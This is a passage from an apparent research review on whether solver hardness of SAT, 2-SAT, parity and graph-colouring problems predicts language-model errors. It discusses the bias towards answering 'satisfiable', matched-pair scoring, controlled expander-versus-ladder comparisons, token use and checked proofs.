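| Hazra and colleagues | MiniSAT's average time at each density, as background | no, 3 to 10 variables pooled |
| Lin and colleagues | Z3 conflicts, averaged over 32 runs | no, larger grids cause more conflicts |
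| Heyman and Zylberberg | success rate of a greedy program | vertices and colours yes, edges no |
| Zhao and colleagues | decisions by Glucose and three other solvers | density yes, variables and clauses no |
| Utsho and colleagues | none for SAT | no, size sets the difficulty |

But several factors that could make a problem harder for a model change together. In random 3-SAT with ten variables, they are closely tied. The formula given earlier, 2^n (7/8)^m, gives the average number of satisfying assignments.

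| Density | Clauses in the prompt | Average number of satisfying assignments, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 269 |
| 2 | 20 | 71 |
| 3 | 30 | 19 |
| 4.3 | 43 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.3 |

As density increases from 1 to 4.3, the prompt gets about four times longer, solutions become about eighty times rarer, and solver effort rises towards its peak. A fall in a model's accuracy over this range could therefore mean that the model handles long prompts poorly, that it guesses assignments and the guesses become less likely to work, or that it searches for a solution and makes mistakes along the way.

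Pooling formulas of different sizes makes the results even harder to interpret. At a density of 4.25, a formula with four variables has 17 clauses, and on average about 10% of its assignments satisfy it. A formula with eight variables has 34 clauses, and the average is about 1%. A plot against density puts both at the same position on the density axis. Pooling also blurs the transition, which comes at a higher density in smaller formulas.

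Accuracy can fall and then rise with density even without anything like a solver's search. A program could try ten random assignments and report "no solution" if none of them works. At a density of 1, about a quarter of assignments succeed, so ten tries find a solution about 95% of the time. Around a density of 3, nearly every formula still has a solution, but ten tries usually miss it, so the program is usually wrong. At high densities almost no formula has a solution, and the program is nearly always right. Its accuracy follows an easy-hard-easy curve although it does the same small amount of work on every formula. The program doesn't fully explain the models' results, because its low point would come somewhat before the transition, and at the transition it would score above the 10% that most models scored. Hazra and colleagues suspect a related shortcut, in which models take a long prompt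 as a sign that no solution exists.

### The case for inherent hardness

Hazra and colleagues argue that inherent hardness explains the drop in accuracy better than size or reasoning depth alone. Their best evidence is that accuracy recovers at high densities. The number of clauses and the prompt length keep growing as density rises, so accuracy would keep falling if only these mattered. The recovery rules out the simplest explanation based on prompt length, but not the shortcuts just described.

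R1's results are better evidence because R1 depends less on such shortcuts. It had little trouble with 2-SAT and Horn formulas of up to ten variables but made more mistakes on 3-SAT formulas of the same sizes near the transition. The number of variables can't explain the difference. Fast methods for 2-SAT and Horn formulas rarely or never have to undo a long series of choices, whereas a backtracking solver often does on 3-SAT. Similarly, in the graph-colouring results, o1-mini and R1 failed most often on graphs where a single pass usually gets stuck.

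The other studies add support because each rules out a different alternative explanation. Accuracy fell in ZebraLogic even though every puzzle had exactly one solution, and in SATQuest even though the density stayed the same. It seems unlikely that each drop had a separate, unrelated cause. But the number of variables or cells grew in both studies, and a model with a small chance of error at each step would do worse on larger problems even if they required no backtracking.

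Some existing data could separate these explanations further. Heyman and Zylberberg sampled up to 50 graphs for each number of edges in their larger problem sets, and published all the problems and responses. They report errors by greedy score and by number of edges, but not by both at once. If R1 makes more mistakes on graphs with low greedy scores even when the numbers of vertices and edges are the same, then neither number can explain the difference.

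## Matched pairs and structured formulas that expose guessing

Below the satisfiability transition, almost every random formula is satisfiable, so a model can usually guess the verdict correctly without reading the clauses. Suppose a test contains 90 satisfiable formulas and 10 unsatisfiable ones. A model that always answers "satisfiable" scores 90%. A model that examines each formula and gets 80% of each kind right scores only 80%, even though it can tell the two kinds apart and the guesser can't. The guesser also has the higher F1 score, 0.95 compared with 0.88. F1 combines the share of satisfiable formulas a model finds with the share of its "satisfiable" verdicts that are right.

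With 10 satisfiable formulas and 90 unsatisfiable ones, the same guesser, which always answers "satisfiable", scores 10%. Its accuracy at any density equals the share of formulas that are satisfiable, so it drops steeply at the transition. This drop looks like that of a model whose reasoning fails where formulas become hard for solvers. Hazra and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their 3-SAT curves by asking for a satisfying assignment.

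### The bias towards "satisfiable"

Many language models behave much like this guesser. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen tested 12 models on random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables, using 320 formulas at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. They asked each model to say whether the formula was satisfiable, give a satisfying assignment if there was one, and report the number of branches (trial choices) and conflicts along the way.

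The solver MiniSat needed the most branches near a density of 4.26 and fewer on either side. The branch counts that the models reported did not show this easy-hard-easy pattern. Most stayed low or fluctuated, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose sharply. This is weak evidence about how the models worked, because a model can report a branch count without having counted any branches.

Most models kept answering "satisfiable" at densities where almost no formulas are satisfiable. Their accuracy was close to 100% at a density of 3.5 and close to zero at 5.0 and above. Solvers find formulas near 4.26 harder than those at 5.0, so if solver hardness predicted the models' failures, accuracy would be lower near 4.26 than at 5.0. A fixed preference for "satisfiable" would instead produce the low accuracy seen at 5.0 and above. GPT-5 was the only model whose share of "satisfiable" answers followed the true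 share downwards, though later and more gradually. The reasoning model o1 leaned towards "unsatisfiable" more than the other leading models did.

Verma found the same bias on smaller formulas. Llama 3.3 was right on 92% of random satisfiable formulas with about 3 clauses per variable, but on only 27% of random unsatisfiable ones with about 6. Llama 4 was right on 100% of the satisfiable formulas and 0% of the unsatisfiable ones. The ratio of clauses to variables would have separated the two groups perfectly, so Llama 4 was not using even that shortcut.

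To see how the bias changes with size, Zhang and colleagues collected unsatisfiable formulas at densities from 3.5 to 4.0, where such formulas are uncommon. They used 70 formulas at each of 13 sizes, from 5 to 140 variables, but stopped testing some models early. The share of correct verdicts fell as formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables onwards. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than the general-purpose models but also declined. A test of only unsatisfiable formulas has the opposite weakness, because a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would get full marks.

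### Pairs that differ by a small edit

Matched pairs remove the advantage of either guess. Zhang and colleagues took each unsatisfiable formula and edited it until MiniSat confirmed that the result was satisfiable. They first tried reversing one literal, then replacing a literal with another variable, then deleting a clause. The five-clause formula from the opening section shows how little has to change:

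- Unsatisfiable: (A or B), (not A or C), (not B or not C), (not A or not C), (not B or C)
- Satisfiable: (A or B), (not A or C), (not B or not C), (not A or not C), (B or C)

Only one literal differs, yet the second formula has a solution, with A false, B true and C false.

The idea predates these language models. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, added random clauses to a formula until it became unsatisfiable, then reversed one literal in the last clause to make a satisfiable partner. The reversal always works because any assignment that satisfied the earlier clauses must make every literal in the last clause false, so reversing one makes that clause true. They trained a small neural network on these pairs, giving it only the correct verdicts. The network answered "unsatisfiable" with low confidence until it found a solution, then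 switched to "satisfiable" with high confidence. It was right on 96% of unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of satisfiable ones, the reverse of the usual bias in language models.

To score matched pairs, Zhang and colleagues introduced the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), which is the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right. For M pairs,

ADR = (1/M) Σ 1(both verdicts in pair i are right),

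where the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The table compares it with accuracy for four imaginary models.

| Behaviour | Accuracy | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "satisfiable" | 50% | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin for each formula | 50% | 0.25 |
| Right on all satisfiable formulas and 60% of unsatisfiable ones | 80% | 0.60 |
| Right on 80% of each kind, independently | 80% | 0.64 |

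If r_S and r_U are the shares of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas that a model gets right, then

max(0, r_S + r_U − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(r_S, r_U).

The upper limit means that doing well on one kind of formula can't make up for doing badly on the other. A model that ignores the formula and answers "satisfiable" with probability q has an expected ADR of q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. A score well above 0.25 therefore shows that the model can tell the formulas apart. A score below 0.25 may only reflect a strong bias toward one answer, so it doesn't show that the formulas are hard.

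On the smallest 3-SAT formulas, ADR was close to 1. From 25 variables onwards, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 50%, and models without reasoning training typically had an ADR below 0.2. GPT-5's ADR was 0.79 at 25 variables and 0.35 at 50. Only about 20% of its runs at 50 variables finished, so at most about 20% of the pairs can have two verdicts. The 0.35 must therefore exclude unfinished pairs, and GPT-5's ADR over all pairs would be lower.

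ADR also shows how often the edit fails to change a model's verdict. On pairs made from graph-colouring problems, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77% and an ADR of 0.60. These numbers imply that it got both verdicts wrong in about 6% of the pairs and exactly one right in about 34%. In that 34%, it gave both problems the same verdict.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 2-SAT pairs of up to 50 variables. GPT-5 kept a high ADR throughout, DeepSeek's reasoning model dipped at 25 variables, and Claude Opus 4 failed on almost every pair with more than 10 variables. At 50 variables, GPT-5 did better on 2-SAT than on 3-SAT, which fits the view that harder search causes more errors. But the 3-SAT formulas had up to 200 clauses, while 2-SAT formulas near their own transition have only about one clause per variable, so the difference in length may also explain the result.

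### The same formulas as graph and packing problems

A model that works out the logic should reach the same answer however the problem is presented. Zhang and colleagues converted their 3-SAT pairs into two other problems whose answers match those of the original formulas. The first, vertex cover, is to choose at most k points in a network so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. The second, their version of 3D packing, is to place objects in a space under rules that mirror the clauses.

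| | Vertex cover | 3D packing |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as on the formula | 75.3% | 80.2% |
| When verdicts differed, the formula verdict was right | 73% | 53% |
| When verdicts differed, the other verdict was right | 27% | 47% |

A stable bias would also produce the high agreement that Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that models apply stable decision rules across representations. A model that answered "yes" 90% of the time in both versions, without reading either, would give matching answers on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of instances.

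GPT-5's scores are harder to explain by bias. Its ADR at 25 variables was 0.79 on the formulas but only about 0.27 on the matching vertex-cover problems. The conversion preserves the answer but makes the problem much larger. The textbook conversion turns each variable into two connected points and each clause into a triangle, so a formula with 25 variables and 94 clauses produces a network of 332 points and 589 lines. The extra length alone could account for much of the drop.

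### 2-SAT formulas with a known structure

Random formulas leave it unclear which part of a problem caused a model to fail. Es-sebbani and colleagues instead built 2-SAT formulas around particular structures. They chose 2-SAT because programs can solve it in time proportional to the length of the formula, so their conference slides describe a failure as "a reasoning gap, not a search gap".

The fast method treats each clause as a pair of implications. The clause (A or B) means that if A is false then B is true, and if B is false then A is true. A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable's implications lead from the variable to its negation and back again. In the five-clause formula, the loop is

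A → C → not A → B → C → not B → A.

The benchmark has four main families.

| Family | Answer | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction cycle | unsatisfiable | one chain of implications leads from a literal to its negation, and another leads back |
| Free variables | satisfiable | a few variables can take any value, and every other variable must equal one of them or its opposite |
| Backbone | satisfiable | pairs of clauses force some variables to a single value |
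| Bridge | satisfiable | one group of variables appears without "not", another appears with it, and a single clause connects the groups |

Es-sebbani and colleagues generated ten formulas for each setting and wrote each in six ways, for example as rules about team membership or lit rooms. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on contradiction cycles for five of the seven models they tested.

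| Clauses | Llama 3.3 70B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | QwQ 32B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 95 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 75 | 97 | 95 | 98 |
| 20 | 18 | 15 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| 50 | 12 | 0 | 40 | 57 | 82 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 45 | 40 | 77 |

Each figure is based on only ten formulas, so small differences mean little, but the overall decline is large. As with the five-clause formula, a clause-learning solver needs at most two conflicts to refute a contradiction cycle of any length, one for each chain. The conflict count therefore cannot explain why GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92% to 40%. Errors that build up along a chain of deductions could explain the drop, as could the longer prompt.

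Moving the turning point in the cycle changes the lengths of the two chains while the total length stays fixed. At 75 clauses, models did worse when the two chains were about equally long than when one was very short. The difference was statistically significant only at that size, so it offers limited support for the idea that long chains cause the errors.

### Reordering, filler and repetition

Es-sebbani and colleagues also tested changes that don't affect the answer. Shuffling the clauses significantly changed performance in all four families. It lowered performance on backbone formulas but raised it on free-variable formulas, perhaps because adjacent related clauses had led models to settle too early on a wrong pattern. Moving only the bridge clause made no significant difference, and Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that many models begin by restating the clauses as an unordered list.

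Filler clauses use new variables and are easy to satisfy separately, so they lengthen the formula without changing whether it has a solution. Adding them significantly lowered scores on the three satisfiable families. The effect on contradiction cycles was not significant, but that test used 75 core clauses, a size at which accuracy had already levelled off.

Comparing formulas with the same total number of clauses is more useful. Free-variable formulas with 20 core clauses and 30 filler clauses could be easier for models than formulas with 50 core clauses. The prompts were about the same length, so the content of the clauses must also have mattered.

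Fifty backbone clauses followed by a copy with renamed variables were about as hard for the models as 100 distinct clauses, and the models rarely used the repetition in their written reasoning.

### Correct verdicts without a witness

The table gives the scores that Es-sebbani and colleagues report on the satisfiable families, as percentages with the verdict first and the witness second.

| Family and clauses | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-Next 80B | GPT-OSS-120B |
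|---|---|---|---|
| Free variables, 10 | 100 / 2 | 100 / 92 | 100 / 83 |
| Free variables, 50 | 93 / 0 | 98 / 8 | 100 / 8 |
| Backbone, 20 | 100 / 63 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 97 |
| Backbone, 100 | 100 / 50 | 98 / 73 | 100 / 83 |
| Bridge, 20 | 100 / 37 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Bridge, 100 | 100 / 2 | 92 / 23 | 100 / 53 |

On free-variable formulas with 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered "satisfiable" every time, but only 8% of its assignments satisfied the formula. Scoring only the verdicts would miss these failures.

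A solver never meets a conflict on a free-variable formula. Whichever variable it sets first, unit propagation fills in all the variables tied to it, and the solver moves on to the next group. Models did worse when the share of free variables rose and the number of clauses stayed fixed, even though this change multiplies the solutions. A search that succeeds by finding one of many solutions by chance should have done better.

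Witness scores also have a weakness, because longer answers leave more room for slips, as with the larger ZebraLogic grids. A 50-clause formula in this family has 25 variables whose values depend on others, so a model that set each one correctly 90% of the time would get the whole assignment right only about 7% of the time. A low witness score may therefore reflect copying errors more than a failure to understand the formula.

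The gap between verdicts and witnesses also appears beyond 2-SAT. In *SATBench*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned SAT formulas into 2,100 story puzzles and asked models to justify their verdicts. Models were correct more often on satisfiable puzzles than on unsatisfiable ones, but the justifications for their correct verdicts were less reliable on the satisfiable puzzles. A language model, GPT-4o, judged the justifications, so this evidence is weaker than a direct check of each assignment.

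These results make verdict accuracy alone a poor test of whether solver hardness predicts failure. A model can give the right verdict because its bias happens to match the answer, so a change in the mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas can look like a change in difficulty. Asking for a satisfying assignment fixes this for satisfiable formulas. For unsatisfiable ones, researchers can score matched pairs or compare them only with other unsatisfiable formulas.

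### Are the failures due to length limits or weak models?

Output limits explain some of the failures. In the tests by Es-sebbani and colleagues, which score cut-off answers as wrong, Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its limit of 16,384 tokens on 30.5% of prompts. GPT-OSS-120B had twice that limit and never reached it. The next table separates cut-off answers from wrong conclusions on contradiction cycles. The middle column averages each model's failure rate over the seven sizes tested, and the last column gives the share of formulas the model wrongly called satisfiable.

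| Model | All failures | Wrong "satisfiable" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| QwQ 32B | 34.1% | 34.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 60.7% | 33.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 67.9% | 20.2% |

Nearly every failure by the first four models was a completed answer with the wrong verdict, which a higher token limit would not have changed. A large share of the two Phi models' failures were missing or unreadable answers. A higher limit might have prevented some of these, as well as some of GPT-5's unfinished runs on 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables.

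From the start, Sourav and Balwani (2026) counted cut-off answers separately in *The Tell-Tale Trace*. On unsatisfiable formulas, 80% of Llama 3 70B's completed answers were still "satisfiable". They then reran 60 unsatisfiable formulas with a prompt that told the model to split the problem into cases, follow the consequences and look for contradictions. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 85%, compared with 10% after a plain request to try again. Much of the failure thus depended on how the model approached the task. But the new prompt also told the model to answer "satisfiable" only after checking a complete assignment, and the rerun included no satisfiable formulas. A prompt that just biased the model toward "unsatisfiable" would have scored as well, and matched pairs would show whether this one did so.

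A stronger objection is that these models are simply weak. Llama 3.3 70B is not a reasoning model, so its near-constant "satisfiable" verdicts are little evidence about models that are. Qwen3-Next 80B did far better, and GPT-5 handled 2-SAT pairs at sizes where Claude Opus 4 failed almost completely. Zhao and colleagues also improved a model's scores by fine-tuning it with rewards from machine-checked SAT answers. The gains carried over to larger formulas, but not reliably to new wordings. Later models will probably solve 2-SAT at the sizes where today's models fail.

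Better models would fail at a different point, but solver conflicts still wouldn't predict it well. Even the best of the models that Es-sebbani and colleagues tested failed on formulas that a solver finishes with two conflicts or none, so something other than solver hardness must cause many of the models' errors. Solver hardness could still add to those errors, and parity formulas on different graphs allow a controlled test of whether it does.

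## Controlled comparisons of formulas with long and short proofs

A parity formula whose charges add up to an odd number is unsatisfiable on any graph. Changing the graph can therefore change the length of the shortest resolution proof without changing the correct answer. If proof length affects language models, they should make more errors on expanders, where proofs are long, than on ladders, where proofs are short.

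### Equal numbers of clauses

Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, proposed using proof length to understand why language models fail on unsatisfiable formulas. They argue that the settings SAT benchmarks usually vary, such as the number of clauses or the distance from the phase transition, don't directly measure how hard it is to prove that no solution exists. In a preliminary study, they tested models on parity formulas with equal numbers of clauses but different graph structures. Formulas with some structures were much harder for the models than others. The models also often had a strong bias towards one verdict, which average accuracy didn't show.

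Formulas with the same number of clauses can differ in other ways. In a parity formula, a vertex with d edges needs 2^(d−1) clauses of d literals each, one for every setting of its edges with the wrong parity. The table shows three kinds of graph that each give 80 clauses.

| Edges at each vertex | Vertices | Variables | Literals in the whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 240 |
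| 4 | 10 | 20 | 320 |

The formula in the bottom row has twice as many literals as the one in the top row, but half as many variables. According to Verma, the families that Jiang and Cai compared differed in number of variables, prompt length and clause length. Any of these could explain why some families were harder. Jiang and Cai compared whole families and left for future work the question of whether solver effort predicts errors on individual formulas.

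### Nearly equal density as well

Verma designed a closer match in July 2026. The expander formulas use random graphs with three edges at every vertex. The ladder formulas use graphs with three edges at every vertex except the four corners, which have two. Nearly all the clauses in large formulas of both kinds therefore have three literals. At about 60 variables, the expander formulas have 2.67 clauses per variable and the ladder formulas have 2.62.

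Small expander and ladder formulas match less closely in size. An expander formula with 12 variables has 32 clauses, while the closest ladder formula in size has 10 variables and 24 clauses, eight of them with only two literals. A model that does worse on longer prompts only because they are longer would then do better on the ladder formulas, and the difference would look like an effect of proof length.

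The table gives the median number of conflicts that the solver Glucose needed on ten formulas of each kind.

| Variables (approximate) | Expander | Ladder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.5 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 18 | 68.5 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 24 | 113 | 33 | 3.4 |
| 36 | 550 | 59 | 9.3 |
| 48 | 2,551 | 84 | 30.4 |
| 60 | 5,550 | 117 | 47.4 |

With means instead of medians, the ratio at the largest size is 51. The five other solvers gave mean ratios from 32 to 227 at that size.

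But Verma tested the models only on smaller formulas, with 12 to 30 variables, because the models get almost every unsatisfiable formula wrong at larger sizes. Up to 24 variables, Glucose needed only about three and a half times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders, so the contrast in the models' tests was much smaller than the figure of 51 implies.

### The gap changes direction between models

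Three models each gave verdicts on the same 243 formulas, 60 from each of four families plus three pigeonhole formulas. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

| Formulas | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 92 | 100 | 38 |
| Parity on expanders | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Parity on ladders | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 27 | 0 | 2 |
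| Pigeonhole (three formulas) | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Ladder minus expander | +20 | −32 | +17 |

Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 did better on ladders, as one would expect if long proofs cause errors, but Llama 4 did much better on expanders. Mistral's 15-point gap is inconclusive. With 60 formulas in each family, a gap at least that large would occur by chance with probability 0.06 if the two families were equally hard. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gaps of Llama 3.3 (p = 0.015) and Llama 4 (p < 0.001).

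The average gap across all three models is +1.7 points (p = 0.74). It is small because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so the graph may still have made a difference to individual models.

Verma set two conditions for concluding that solver hardness carries over to models. At least two of the three models had to show a statistically reliable gap of 20 points or more in favour of ladders, and correct answers had to become significantly rarer as conflicts increased. Only Llama 3.3 showed such a gap, and no model showed the required decline in correct answers. Verma recorded the conditions but can't show that this happened before the results came in, so doesn't describe the accuracy experiment as preregistered.

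Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, correctness correlated at +0.15 with the logarithm of the conflict count. If solver hardness caused the errors, the correlation should have been negative. It was +0.03 for Llama 3.3, +0.28 for Llama 4 and +0.16 for Mistral.

Much of this correlation probably comes from differences between families of formulas. Glucose needed the fewest conflicts to solve the random unsatisfiable formulas, yet the models got most of them wrong. These formulas are also the longest, with 144 clauses at 24 variables, compared with 64 for an expander formula. The result is good evidence that conflict counts don't rank different families by difficulty for these models, but much weaker evidence about whether conflict counts rank formulas within a family.

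### Parity formulas without satisfiable partners

All the parity formulas in this experiment are unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy on them is the share it calls unsatisfiable. Llama 4 scored 53% on expanders, but it might have got the same score by guessing at random whenever a formula looked unfamiliar. The bias towards "satisfiable" described earlier adds to the problem, because its strength may depend on what a formula looks like.

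Satisfiable partners would be easy to make by changing the charge of one vertex. The total charge then becomes even, so the formula has a solution if the graph is connected. In the triangle example, changing the charges from 1, 0 and 0 to 0, 0 and 0 gives a formula that is satisfied when x, y and z are all false. The graph, the number of clauses and their lengths stay the same, so a researcher could score the two formulas as a matched pair. Without such pairs, the gaps in the table may reflect how the graph changes a model's guesses more than how it affects the model's reasoning.

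None of the three models is a reasoning model. The only reasoning model in the accuracy experiment was GPT-OSS-120B, which Verma excluded because most of its answers had no readable verdict. Including it changes the pooled gap to +2.5 points (p = 0.55), but missing verdicts count as errors, so this result mostly reflects how often the model gave no readable verdict.

### Renaming variables and shuffling clauses

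Es-sebbani and colleagues point out that if reasoning models work roughly as solvers do, changes that preserve a formula's meaning should not affect their performance. Verma made such changes to five pigeonhole formulas, with three to seven holes, and tested two general-purpose models on the standard version and 15 altered versions of each. The altered versions had renamed variables, shuffled clauses and shuffled literals.

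These changes can't affect the length of the shortest proof, because every step of a proof carries over. In the five-clause formula from the opening section, (not A or C) and (not A or not C) give (not A). If the names A and B are swapped, (not B or C) and (not B or not C) give (not B) by the same step.

Llama 3.3 was right on all five standard versions but on only 6.7% of the altered ones. The drop in accuracy ranged from 87 to 100 percentage points across the formulas. Llama 4 was wrong on all five standard versions and right on 6.7% of the altered ones. Its correct answers were all on versions of the smallest formula.

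A two-sided sign test on only five independent formulas cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, because even if all five fall, p = 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625. But the test uses only the direction of each change, not its size, and five falls this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Llama 3.3 may have answered "unsatisfiable" because it associated the usual layout of a pigeonhole formula with that answer. To check this, Verma gave it 48 satisfiable formulas that looked like pigeonhole formulas. It wrongly called 18.8% of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. The layout therefore influenced its answers, but if it had relied on the layout alone, it would have called nearly all the lookalikes unsatisfiable. For Llama 4, the two error rates differed by only 2.1 percentage points.

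Rewriting a formula therefore lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy by far more than the 20-point difference between ladders and expanders. A study that compares families in their standard layouts may be measuring how familiar each layout is to the model.

### Tokens used on hard and easy formulas

A model might work longer on formulas with long proofs even if its verdicts are no better. Verma tested this in a preregistered experiment that included a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The model first attempted the same 243 formulas with a cap of 16,384 tokens, then a new set of larger formulas with a cap of 32,768. The table gives the median number of tokens it used on parity formulas.

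| Token cap | Expander | Ladder | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 8,385 | 9,998 | 0.012 |
| 32,768 | 19,976 | 17,889 | 0.17 |

Under the lower cap, Nemotron used more tokens on the formulas with short proofs. Under the higher cap, it used more on those with long proofs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The medians leave out answers without a readable verdict and answers that used at least 95% of the cap. These omissions probably don't explain the result under the lower cap, where 53 of the 60 expander formulas and 48 of the 60 ladder formulas remained. If the missing answers were mostly long, including them would probably raise the ladder median more than the expander median.

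Among the expander formulas under the lower cap, token use correlated with conflicts at 0.33, but the correlation fell to −0.01 after accounting for formula length. Nemotron seems to have written more because the formulas were longer. Glucose needed as many as 11,579 conflicts on some of the larger expander formulas, and Nemotron could not have written out a search that long even under the higher cap.

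Nemotron used the most tokens on random unsatisfiable formulas, which are the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose. It gave a readable verdict on 28 of them, and all 28 answers reached the 16,384-token cap. Its accuracy on this family was 3.6%, compared with 100% on random satisfiable formulas. One possible reason is that a model can settle a parity formula quickly by adding up its equations, while a random formula has no such shortcut. The random formulas were also much longer.

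The three general-purpose models did not use more tokens on expanders than on ladders either. For example, Llama 3.3 used a median of 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders.

### Asking for the whole proof

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) ask models to write proofs that a program can check, rather than one-word verdicts, which reveal little about how a model reached them. One of their tasks has 300 problems, each with premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so a model gains nothing by guessing whether the conclusion follows.

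Sixty of the problems use parity formulas. Another 70 are subset-cardinality problems, each built on a network whose lines join points on the left to points on the right. At least half of the lines at each left point must be selected, and at most half at each right point. In the unsatisfiable cases, the left side needs more selected lines in total than the right side allows. The problem expresses these limits as logical formulas without numbers, so a model has to work out the counting argument itself.

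At each step of a proof, the model writes a new formula and lists up to five earlier ones that it follows from. A SAT solver then checks the step. Without the limit of five, a model could list all the premises and write the conclusion in a single step. OpenAI's models tried to do this before Arkoudas and Batzoglou introduced the limit.

The parity formula on a triangle has six clauses, one more than a single step can combine, so the proof takes two steps. The first step combines (x or y) and (not x or not y) into "x is true exactly when y is false". The second derives a contradiction from that statement and the other four clauses.

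The table shows the scores of the two best models, out of 24 tested, with and without automatic repair of small errors in notation.

| Model | With repair | Without repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 49% |

Both models solved every problem in one family of formulas about a ring of variables. No model reached 40% on the subset-cardinality problems, and the parity problems were also among the hardest. Gemini 3.1 must still have solved at least 18 of the 60 parity problems, because with fewer its total would be below 72% even if it had solved every problem outside the parity and subset-cardinality families.

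### Do long resolution proofs explain the low scores?

Large formulas of both kinds can require very long resolution proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou see a similar weakness in resolution and language models. Both are good at finding contradictions among a few formulas, but in these problems the contradiction appears only when many are combined. This seems to support Jiang and Cai's proposal that proof length can explain failures on unsatisfiable formulas.

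But proof length is unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores. Every problem in the task has a resolution proof of fewer than 300 steps, and most have a proof of fewer than 150. Models also did well on some families with larger problems. The proof language allows shortcuts that resolution lacks, since one step can combine two parity equations into a third, as in the triangle example. The hard part may be recognizing that the formulas express parity or counting. The families also differ in many other ways, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou did not match them as closely as Verma matched expanders and ladders.

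### Mistakes that a verdict would hide

The written proofs also show where models go wrong. In one proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15", which is invalid because A16 alone could be true. When asked about this step separately, it rejected the step and gave a counterexample. Arkoudas and Batzoglou repeated this check with nine leading models, taking one faulty step from each proof that contained a logical error. Every model rejected all of its own faulty steps, including 61 from Gemini 3.1 and 58 from GPT-5.2, so ignorance of the rule can't explain these mistakes. A model asked only for a verdict could make the same mistake and still give the right answer.

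Gemini 3.1 made about 1,046 logical errors, roughly one per 40 lines of proof. If errors occurred independently at a rate e per line, a proof of T lines would have a (1 − e)^T chance of containing none. That is only about 3% for a proof of Gemini's average length, about 140 lines, yet 72% of its proofs were correct. All the errors were in 61 proofs, which averaged about 17 each. One early mistake may have led to many others, or Gemini may have been unable to find a valid argument for those problems. Either way, the formula doesn't describe Gemini's failures.

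### What stronger models could still show

Verma's results show that a formula that is harder for a solver isn't necessarily harder for a language model. But they don't show that proof length never matters, because the models tested for accuracy were often wrong even on the easier formulas, and the difference in solver effort was small at the sizes those models could handle.

A stronger model could be tested at 36 to 60 variables, where that difference is large. A gap that widened as formulas grew would suggest that the model searches like a solver, while a small gap would suggest that it uses a shortcut, such as adding up the parity equations.

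Models seem able to find such shortcuts. In more than a dozen of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's 70 graph-colouring problems, Gemini 3.1 worked out that the formulas described a graph and reasoned about the graph directly. In one case it found four points all connected to each other, so three colours were not enough. It was less successful at finding hidden parity and counting arguments.

A fair test would pair each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one, shuffle the clauses, rename the variables, and give the model enough tokens to finish. If a model solved most ladder formulas on this test but did much worse on expanders, that would be good evidence that proof length matters. If it did equally well on both, that would be stronger evidence than Verma's results that proof length doesn't matter, because guessing could no longer explain the scores.

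## Evidence from reasoning traces and their length

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. If a model searches as a solver does, its traces should be longer and contain more abandoned attempts on instances that cause more conflicts for the solver. Verma's token counts do not show this pattern on parity formulas, but some results on puzzles do.

### Four puzzles and a fall in effort

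Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles of adjustable size.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | swap n red and n blue checkers by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | ferry n actors and their n agents, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is present | 11 for three pairs |
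| Blocks World | restack n blocks in a given order, moving only top blocks | roughly proportional to n |

A program checked every move. The main comparison was between reasoning and ordinary versions of the same models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions were ahead on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones.

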